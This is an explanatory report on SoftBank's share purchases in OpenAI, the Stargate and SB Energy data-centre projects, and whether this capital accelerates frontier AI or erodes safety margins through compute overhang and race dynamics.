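# SoftBank's capital and the pace of frontier AI development

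## What has SoftBank paid for?

Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank in Japan in 1981 and still runs it. The company began by distributing software, became a telecoms operator, and now mainly invests in technology businesses, including the chip designer Arm, which it controls. Since September 2024 SoftBank has been buying shares in OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. By October 2026 it had paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI. SoftBank also controls SB Energy, which builds power plants and data centres and whose main tenant is OpenAI. People disagree about whether this money has made AI develop faster, whether it pushes AI laboratories to take less care, and whether SoftBank can keep financing these investments. All three disputes depend on what the money has bought so far, which is less than readers might expect from the headline figures.

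### Compute and its cost

OpenAI is one of a handful of companies working on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Developers need computing power (compute), mostly from specialised chips in data centres, to train models and then to run them. Training uses tens of thousands of chips or more, working together for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside a model until it predicts or solves what its developers want. Once the model is on sale, answering each user's question takes more chip time. Developers therefore have to secure chips, buildings and electricity long before the resulting model earns anything, which is the main reason frontier laboratories raise so much capital.

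Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures compute in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in Epoch AI's data-centre directory, projects that a single OpenAI site will have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

Companies more often measure capacity in gigawatts (GW), because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a traditional nuclear reactor, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026), and can power roughly 750,000 American homes at once, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026). Nvidia says 4.25 GW can run about 1.5 million of its chips, according to 정's *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美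 나스닥 상장 추진* (2026). That is about 2.8 kilowatts for each chip and the equipment around it.

Developers quote gigawatts in two ways. Some figures cover only the computers' power, which the industry labels "IT" gigawatts, while others cover the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. At SB Energy's largest planned campus, NVIDIA (2026) expects at least 10 GW of new generation to yield 8 GW for the computers.

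OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank have described their joint building programme as $500 billion for 10 GW, or about $50 billion per gigawatt, without specifying which kind of gigawatt they meant. Very little of that is the cost of generating electricity. Bloomberg put a 9.2 GW gas plant for the Ohio campus at $33 billion, under $4 billion per gigawatt. At $50 billion per gigawatt, everything SoftBank has paid for OpenAI shares would build about 1.3 GW, a sixth of what OpenAI has signed up for at one site.

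### The shares

SoftBank's large purchases began on 31 March 2025, when it committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI. According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank paid $7.5 billion of this in April 2025 and $22.5 billion on 26 December, and other investors in the deal paid $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion. The full sum depended on OpenAI completing its restructuring, which it did in October 2025. By the end of the year SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI.

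Within two months, on 27 February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI through its Vision Fund 2, in three equal parts. According to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), the money buys preferred shares, which convert to ordinary shares if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, at a price that valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank put its earlier investment, counted from September 2024, at $34.6 billion. Of this, $30 billion was its own part of the 2025 commitment, so about $4.6 billion had gone into other purchases.

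SoftBank made all three payments on schedule. It paid the first $10 billion on 1 April and the second on 1 July, borrowing the full amount each time, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It made the third payment on 1 October. Citing SoftBank's results of 10 November, the Chinese news site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) that the completed investment brought SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%.

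SoftBank was one of several investors in OpenAI's 2026 funding round, which brought in $122 billion in commitments and valued the company at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. SoftBank's $30 billion made up about a quarter of the round, while its own money had made up nearly three quarters of the 2025 deal.

The shares had also become much more expensive by this round, so SoftBank nearly doubled its total outlay but raised its stake by only about two percentage points. New money from SoftBank and others raised OpenAI's value from $730 billion to $852 billion, and the new shares diluted SoftBank's existing 11% holding to about 9.4%. SoftBank's $30 billion bought a further 3.5%, bringing its stake to just under 13%. At the round's price, that stake is worth about $110 billion, well above what SoftBank paid, because it bought most of its shares when OpenAI was much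 cheaper. SoftBank has valued the holding at $99.6 billion in its own accounts, according to *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026). Both values are estimates of what the shares might fetch, and OpenAI can spend only the cash that investors hand over.

### Stargate

The best-known number in SoftBank's dealings with OpenAI is $500 billion, the amount that a new company called Stargate intended to invest over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. The plan was announced at the White House on 21 January 2025. According to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The first equity was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took "financial responsibility" and OpenAI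 "operational responsibility", with Son as chairman. SoftBank was responsible for raising the money from the partners and others, but it has neither paid nor promised to pay the full $500 billion itself.

Much confusion about SoftBank comes from mixing up the stages that sums like this pass through. An announced sum is a statement of intent. A committed sum is one that somebody has signed a contract to pay, usually on conditions. A spent sum has left the payer's account. SoftBank committed its latest $30 billion for OpenAI in February 2026 and had spent all of it by 1 October. Stargate's $500 billion started as an announcement, and the companies later described it in firmer terms. In January 2025 they wrote that Stargate "intends to invest", and *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (Gerut, 2025) reported that Son presented the $500 billion as a goal.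 By September, SoftBank and its partners were calling it the "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January" (SoftBank, 2025). The January text contains no figure in gigawatts and does not call the money a commitment.

In September 2025, the partners had plans for nearly 7 GW of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over the following three years. One campus, in Abilene, Texas, was already running on Oracle's cloud.

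The meaning of "Stargate" had also changed by then. It started as a company with four funders, but in the September text it was OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and included sites that Oracle was developing under a separate agreement with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion. SoftBank's part of the new plans was two sites, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, which the partners said could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. Readers can therefore learn little about SoftBank's own spending from a dollar figure for Stargate.

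### The data centres

SoftBank's money supports OpenAI's work in two ways. SoftBank buys shares in OpenAI, which gives OpenAI money it can spend at once on chips, salaries or rent. It also builds data centres through its subsidiary SB Energy. OpenAI gets nothing from a data centre until it is ready, and then pays SB Energy for it. The share purchases have already provided tens of billions of dollars, while the data centre projects have so far produced construction sites and contracts.

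SB Energy started in 2019 as a developer of renewable energy and moved into AI infrastructure only in 2025, when it bought a data-centre construction and operations firm, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). In January 2026 SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in SB Energy, and OpenAI signed a lease for 1.2 GW in Milam County (OpenAI, 2026). At the end of August SB Energy applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, though by October it was considering waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

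The listing documents name three campuses with tenants.

| Campus | Tenant | Size | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, Austin, Texas | A SoftBank affiliate, for 15 years | About 50 MW for the computers in the first phase | Under construction; no revenue before the end of 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | 1.2 GW in OpenAI's lease announcement; about 750 MW on SB Energy's website | Under construction; no revenue before the end of 2026 |
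| PORTS-Pike, Pike County, Ohio | OpenAI, for 20 years | About 8 GW for the computers; 10 GW for the whole site | First 800 MW in 2028; completion in 2032 |

Cosmos will do little for OpenAI directly, since SoftBank is renting it. The campus occupies the manufacturer 3M's former offices and laboratories, and SB Energy's spokesperson told the local newspaper that it would remain a research and development site. But Haaland (2026), in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center*, found that the company calls it a data centre dozens of times in its filing and gives an expected rent of about $2.5 billion over the 15 years. Graphcore, a chip company that SoftBank owns, has its American engineering headquarters there.

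The two sizes given for Milam County are hard to reconcile. SB Energy's *Digital infrastructure* gives the lower one, which fits the filing. Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* summarizes that filing: the company has 0.8 GW under construction, counting only power for the computers, and building has begun only at Cosmos and Milam County. Subtracting the 50 MW at Cosmos leaves about 750 MW. The 1.2 GW may be the power for the whole site, or it may include later phases; neither company explains it in these documents. The opening date is also imprecise. In January 2026 SB Energy expected its first facilities to enter service "starting in 2026", without naming Milam County.

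PORTS-Pike is the largest of the three, with 8.0 of the 8.8 GW of computer power in SB Energy's portfolio. The company had not started building there when it filed to list its shares. The campus will stand on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. The first 800 MW can draw largely on existing grid equipment, so 2028 is a plausible date for it, but the rest needs new power stations and transmission lines. A different SoftBank affiliate is developing the gas plant, which nobody had financed or begun to build at the time of the filing.

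OpenAI (2026) wants the leased site for "frontier training and growing demand for our products", but it will start paying for the lease only as finished capacity becomes available, and it plans to pay out of revenue and capital from investors. The development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing, and SB Energy wrote in its filing that it could give no assurance of finishing on time "or at all". The lease is a commitment in the sense given above, a signed contract with conditions.

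SB Energy has signed data-centre contracts much faster than it has built data centres. Latitude Media found a backlog of $439 billion in the company's filing, meaning revenue it expects from contracts it has already signed, of which $430 billion was for data centres. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $138.7 million. At the time of the filing, SB Energy had about 2.2 GW of solar and battery projects in operation but no data centres. So by the autumn of 2026, SoftBank's money had not contributed to OpenAI's models through SB Energy's campuses.

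### Son's reasons

Son's stated goal is "artificial super intelligence", or ASI, which would far exceed human abilities and which he expected to solve problems that people had never thought they could solve. At the White House in January 2025, he told reporters that the stage before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), was coming "very, very soon" but was "not the goal". AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When he announced the $30 billion in February 2026, he said the money would "accelerate OpenAI's research and ecosystem expansion" while advancing SoftBank's "own ASI strategy".

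Son also gave ordinary commercial reasons in the same statement. He said that OpenAI was "a clear leader", that it had an unmatched number of users, and that he had strong conviction it would keep growing. An investor who expected only a very profitable software company could have given the same reasons. Companies tend to use grand language at launch events and in press releases, so the talk of superintelligence is better evidence of how Son wants people to see the investment than of how he weighs it in private. Both companies do say that SoftBank's backing speeds up OpenAI's work. When SoftBank completed its 2025 payments, Altman said that its leadership and scale "help us move faster".

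## Has the money made frontier AI develop faster?

SoftBank's money sped up frontier AI only if it gave OpenAI compute that OpenAI would otherwise have lacked, and that compute produced better models sooner. The money's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if SoftBank had stayed out and other investors, lenders and suppliers had responded to its absence. Nobody can observe this effect directly, but there is good evidence on who built OpenAI's data centres, some on where else OpenAI could have found money, and a little on how strongly progress depends on compute.

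### What $64.6 billion buys

At the Stargate partners' price of $50 billion per gigawatt, SoftBank's $64.6 billion would buy about 1.3 GW outright. The one Stargate campus already running, in Abilene, Texas, was cheaper. It cost about $31.2 billion and has 824 MW of power for its computers, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026. At that price, SoftBank's money would buy about 1.7 GW for computers, roughly two campuses like Abilene.

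Abilene has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the world's total at the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Twice Abilene's capacity would be about a tenth of that total, which is a lot for one laboratory.

OpenAI did not spend the money this way, though. It also has to pay staff and answer users' questions, and it rents much of its compute instead of buying it. SoftBank's entire investment would cover about a fifth of OpenAI's agreement with Oracle alone, which is worth more than $300 billion. Money spent on staff or on serving existing customers did not add chips, so 1.3 GW may be too high.

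The estimate may also be too low, because equity helps a company to borrow and to sign leases. A landlord about to spend $30 billion on a campus wants evidence that the tenant can pay for years, and cash from shareholders is part of that evidence. If landlords and lenders put up three additional dollars for each dollar from SoftBank, the $64.6 billion would support about $258 billion of construction, or 5 GW at the partners' price. That ratio is invented, and neither company has disclosed how much lending depended on SoftBank's money. OpenAI has also needed credit support from Nvidia, which is backing the first 4.25 GW of OpenAI's lease at SB Energy's Ohio campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

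### Who built the data centres

In April 2026 Epoch AI surveyed the seven American sites then in Stargate. Based on 2025 announcements, it expected SoftBank to own the computing hardware at two sites and Oracle at the other five. The capacities below are for the whole site, and the progress is as of February to April 2026, except at Abilene.

| Site | Developer | Hardware owner | Planned capacity | Progress |
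|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | All eight buildings running by November 2026, on Epoch AI's estimate |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Roofing on the first building |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundations |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundations |
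| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing on the first building |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared |

SoftBank's two sites make up about 15% of this capacity, and Lordstown is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment. The list does not include the Ohio campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026. If SB Energy completes that campus, SoftBank's sites will have well over half of the combined total, but the first 800 MW are not due until 2028.

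Abilene matters most for the period up to now, and SoftBank's part in it looks small. Builders began clearing the land in May 2024, four months before SoftBank bought its first OpenAI shares and eight months before the White House announcement. Crusoe built the campus, which OpenAI is now using, and Oracle owns the chips. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, among the project's partners. The later Oracle sites follow the same pattern. At Shackelford County, the developer Vantage owns the building and leases it out, according to the data-centre directory Baxtel. In heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the further 4.5 GW that OpenAI and Oracle were planning appears to fall outside the joint venture with SoftBank, although OpenAI calls the locations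 Stargate sites. SoftBank's share purchases may still have helped OpenAI to pay Oracle.

No SB Energy data centre appears to be running yet. When Epoch AI updated its entry *OpenAI Stargate Milam* in July 2026, the site had no computers in operation. According to regulatory filings, the first building was due to be handed over by October, but the tenant must then install and test the chips, and SB Energy expects no revenue from the campus before the end of the year. Epoch AI projects that the site will cost $32.5 billion and be completed at the end of 2028. Comparable sites have taken a median of two to two and a half years to go from land clearing to 1 GW. At that pace Milam would reach 1 GW around January 2028, but Epoch AI added a year because delays are more common than early finishes. It also treats the 1.2 GW in OpenAI's lease announcement as power for the whole site and estimates that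 the computers will use 857 MW, which would explain most of the gap between the two published sizes.

Milam County might have had a data centre without SoftBank. OpenAI had hoped the site would be the first it built for itself, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). OpenAI staff travelled to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Son, and in January 2026 the two sides agreed that SB Energy would build and operate the site. But Tom's Hardware also reported that OpenAI could not finance its own data centres, so SoftBank may have supplied money that OpenAI could not have raised for the site as soon, or at all.

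### Could Microsoft have supplied the compute?

Before SoftBank arrived, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for both money and computers. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became its exclusive partner (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). Microsoft has since committed $13 billion in total and had paid $11.9 billion of that by 30 June 2026 (陆, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, 2026). SoftBank has paid more than five times as much for a stake about half the size of Microsoft's 27%. Microsoft invested its first billion three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had little revenue and probably few other investors willing to risk that much, so it is easier to argue that OpenAI needed that money than that it needed SoftBank's.

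Microsoft's two exclusive rights with OpenAI ended at different times. Until January 2025 its cloud service, Azure, was OpenAI's only cloud provider. The companies then reportedly agreed that OpenAI could get compute elsewhere if Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. This change allowed for Stargate. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models lasted until April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Under the April agreement, Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

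In January 2025 some observers concluded that Microsoft had been too slow, including a commentator on X who wrote that it had not expanded Azure fast enough and was now just another supplier. Altman denied that the partnership was over but added, "We just need moar compute." He had good reason to be polite about a large shareholder, but his answer still implies that OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was providing. When CNBC asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whether Stargate had its money, he replied that he was "good for my $80 billion", meaning Microsoft's planned spending on data centres that year. That budget was for all of Microsoft's customers, and he did not say how much of it was available to OpenAI.

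Both companies' later actions suggest that Microsoft could build quickly but would not dedicate as much capacity to one customer as OpenAI wanted. Microsoft expects to spend $175 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to 陆, more than twice the figure Nadella cited. When OpenAI gave up a planned 900 MW expansion at Abilene, Microsoft made its own agreement with Crusoe for the adjacent site. OpenAI signed very large contracts with Oracle and Amazon as well as Microsoft, so it probably wanted more than any single supplier would have offered. Oracle and its developers have filled most of the gap so far. Microsoft is still a major supplier. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026. SoftBank invested the same amount in OpenAI that quarter.

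### Would other investors have paid?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made an early case against a large effect in *Stargate AI-1* (January 2025). He argued that investments on this scale were already projected and happening. Microsoft's $80 billion a year would come to $400 billion over five years, and he was willing to bet that the total would end up above $500 billion. He also cited a comment that $500 billion by 2029 fitted Epoch AI's earlier estimates of how far AI training could grow by 2030. He did think the money would be a lot if it were both additional and reserved for OpenAI.

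His prediction about Microsoft's spending looks accurate so far. But the industry can spend the forecast sum only if somebody provides it, and SoftBank may be part of why the forecast is coming true. Mowshowitz's comparison is stronger evidence about the industry than about OpenAI, because Microsoft would have built many data centres without SoftBank but would have shared them among thousands of customers.

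SoftBank was much harder for OpenAI to replace in 2025 than in 2026. It supplied $30 billion of the $41 billion in the 2025 deal. If it had refused, OpenAI would have had to find several new investors, accept a lower price for its shares, or raise less. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, as index.vn reported. Without SoftBank's $30 billion, the 2026 round would still have brought in $92 billion of commitments if the other investors had committed the same amounts. Some might have committed less, because a large investor's willingness to buy at a given price reassures the others.

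OpenAI's own sales are a growing alternative to investors' money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and that revenue across the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown even faster. As long as OpenAI's revenue keeps growing like this, a fixed sum from SoftBank makes up a smaller share of its resources each year.

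The effect on frontier AI as a whole is probably smaller than the effect on OpenAI. In Epoch AI's directory, the two largest AI data centres by computer power belong to SpaceXAI (1,246 MW) and to Amazon, which built its site for Anthropic (1,037 MW). Abilene is third. If OpenAI had been short of money, these rivals would have continued, and they might have bought some of the chips that OpenAI uses now. Chipmakers cannot expand output quickly, so at first extra money for one laboratory partly takes chips away from others. Over several years, higher demand encourages chipmakers to build more factories, so the extra money is more likely to increase the total supply of chips.

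### How much does extra compute speed up progress?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measured progress by "time horizon", a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

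Their model works in two steps. The time horizon depends on "effective" training compute, which is the compute used to train a model (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A). Better algorithms, in turn, come from experiments, which also use compute. Extra compute therefore helps twice, through larger training runs and through more experiments. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady exponential rates over the period, and from this the authors derive a simple rule:

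growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

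These delays come from years of slower growth, but losing one investor would more likely leave OpenAI with less compute for a while. The same model can roughly estimate the resulting delay. In the paper's data for OpenAI, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so a laboratory with half the compute would have about half the time horizon. That would put it one doubling, or seven months, behind. With a quarter less compute, it would be about three months behind. SoftBank provided about a quarter of the 2026 funding round, but OpenAI also had revenue and earlier capital to spend, so losing SoftBank's share would probably have cut its compute by less than a quarter. In 2025 the loss might have been larger. In either year the delay would be a matter of months, unless losing the money also slowed OpenAI's growth in later years.

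The model has weaknesses that could make it overstate or understate the effect of slower growth in compute. It rests on the assumption that compute alone limits the discovery of better algorithms. Adding human researchers changes little: halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for diminishing returns to training compute raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. The central relationship was tested on only two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation in time horizon left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, predicted a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow progress "somewhat" and developers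 would partly make up for it by investing more in algorithms.

New methods have also changed the pace. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, models trained to reason before answering improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But reasoning models also use more compute when they answer and during reinforcement learning after their initial training, so the effects of new methods and money are hard to separate.

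### Faster progress without SoftBank

Anthropic, a rival laboratory that SoftBank does not fund, has recently been improving its models faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

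So a frontier laboratory can accelerate sharply without SoftBank, and for reasons other than larger training runs. Capital may still matter a lot, because Anthropic has rich backers of its own. Amazon had invested $8 billion in it by early 2026 and has since added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more. METR also compared Anthropic with its own past, not with a version of the company that had less money. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how much compute limits its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

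Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that this compute accounts for part of the acceleration. In his equation, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, with AI counted as labour. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. He therefore estimates that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half.

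If his equation is roughly right, a given amount of extra compute adds more to progress once AI systems are doing much of the research, because they have more ideas to test. Most of SoftBank's planned capacity will open in 2028 or later. If AI is doing much of the research by then, that capacity could affect the pace of development more than anything SoftBank has paid for so far.

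## Does investor money make laboratories less careful?

If SoftBank's money makes powerful AI arrive sooner, even by months, there may be less time to make that AI safe. Critics also worry that large investments push competing laboratories to hurry, and that investors will use their influence against caution. Most of the evidence is about AI investment in general, and only a little is about SoftBank.

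### Less time for safety research

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some plans for aligning superintelligence rely on research that has not yet produced usable results, and others rely on weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Both kinds of plan need time, and extra compute brings superintelligence closer without necessarily speeding up alignment work. On this argument, anyone who takes the danger of misaligned superintelligence seriously should regard Stargate as bad news.

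Mowshowitz wrote after the Stargate announcement that it was easy to see "how one could despair over our prospects for survival". He expected developers to build AI that outperformed humans at every kind of thinking as fast as they could, with almost no margin for error. He blamed Stargate along with the nationalist rhetoric coming from all sides, including Anthropic, and the pressure created by two new models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

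If losing SoftBank would have delayed OpenAI by a few months, as the rough estimate above suggests, then safety researchers have lost at most about that much time. A month is probably more useful to them late in AI development than early, because they can then study and use systems closer to the ones that worry them. So the argument is stronger against the campuses due to open from 2028 than against the money OpenAI has already spent.

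Safety researchers need compute too, particularly if they plan to use AI to do much of the work. Altman wrote in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that safety progress needed to increase relative to capabilities progress. Extra compute could help with that if OpenAI gave enough of it to safety.

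OpenAI has a poor record of setting aside compute for safety, according to a chronology by the commentator Harlan Stewart that Mowshowitz quoted. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of its compute to safety research, but in May 2024 *Fortune* reported that it had never done so. Two months later, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would keep the promise, and he said yes. When the partners announced Stargate, Stewart asked whether OpenAI would set aside 20% of the new compute for safety. An OpenAI employee who worked on alignment and posts as Roon replied that he would do his part. Mowshowitz believed that Roon would push for more, but did not expect safety to get anywhere near 20%.

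A fifth of Abilene's capacity would be about 165 MW, or some 200,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth of the Ohio campus, if SB Energy finishes it, would be 1.6 GW, nearly twice the whole of Abilene. OpenAI decides how to divide its compute, but SoftBank could have required a minimum share for safety as a condition of its investment. The terms SoftBank published in 2025 contain no such requirement.

### Does building early make AI safer?

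Altman also argued for building AGI soon in his 2023 essay. He wrote that shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a slower "takeoff" (AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it) because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is a stock of unused computing power that would let AI capabilities jump suddenly once someone knew how to use it.

Suppose developers stopped working on AGI for 20 years while the price of compute halved every two and a half years. Compute would then cost 1/256 of its current price, so hardware worth $7 trillion today would cost about $27 billion. The first laboratory to find the right algorithm could buy enough chips to run a vast number of copies at once, before anyone could learn from weaker versions. If developers build AGI while compute is still scarce and expensive, they have to scale it up gradually.

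A year after the essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, argued that this contradicted Altman's own reasoning. He wrote that if scarce compute keeps takeoff slow, anyone who wants a slow takeoff should not try to make compute abundant. "Making compute cheaper speeds things up without any necessary increase in understanding," he wrote. Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. His article was published before SoftBank first acquired OpenAI shares and does not discuss SoftBank, but Mowshowitz reminded readers of the overhang argument when Stargate was announced a year later.

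Defenders of heavy early spending answer that chips pose this danger only while they are available but not yet used for advanced AI. If developers use each new batch as it leaves the factory, capabilities rise in steps, and they can find faults at each one. Some add that AI chips are designed for today's kinds of models, so a radically different and more powerful system might run badly on them.

The counter-argument is that extra chips can make takeoff faster by bringing forward its end more than its beginning. If a chip shortage is the main thing holding back dangerous AI, a cautious developer should want the shortage to last. Specialisation may not help much either, since chip factories can switch to whatever sells best.

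SoftBank's money has gone into shares and data centres, which affect chip supply only indirectly, so Lovely's charge applies less directly to it than to a plan for new chip factories. OpenAI is also unlikely to leave its chips idle, but chips now used to serve customers can later run a much better model. If somebody discovered a far more efficient algorithm after the Ohio campus opened, OpenAI could quickly switch several gigawatts of computers to it.

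Early spending therefore makes takeoff more gradual if progress depends mainly on adding chips, and more sudden if it depends on discoveries that existing chips can exploit. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some reason to worry about the second possibility, since faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration. At the least, Altman's argument is a weak defence of SoftBank's later campuses, which will add chips when AI may be much better at finding new algorithms.

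### How competition can reduce safety

"Race dynamics" is the tendency of competing developers to move faster, or take less care, because each fears falling behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

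A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At an e of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at an e of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is, then neither has a reason to change its choice, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, because half of all wins end in disaster, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, so it also loses 0.005.

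The general solution, when teams lack information about capabilities, is:

s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two teams with an enmity of 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%. AI laboratories sell their models and publish test results, so they know a fair amount about one another's capabilities.

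The percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts. The model also has no variable for money, so anyone applying it to SoftBank has to decide what the money changes. SoftBank's money could keep a laboratory in the race that would otherwise have dropped out, which raises n, the number of competitors, and usually the danger. It could also raise e, if losing hurts more when shareholders have $65 billion at stake.

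But money can make the race safer in this model if it goes to the leader. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e. With e at 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.5. SoftBank said in 2025 that the company it was backing, OpenAI, was the closest to AGI. If SoftBank was right and rivals did not respond, its money gave OpenAI more room to be careful. If rivals matched the money, OpenAI's lead shrank again and everyone had more compute.

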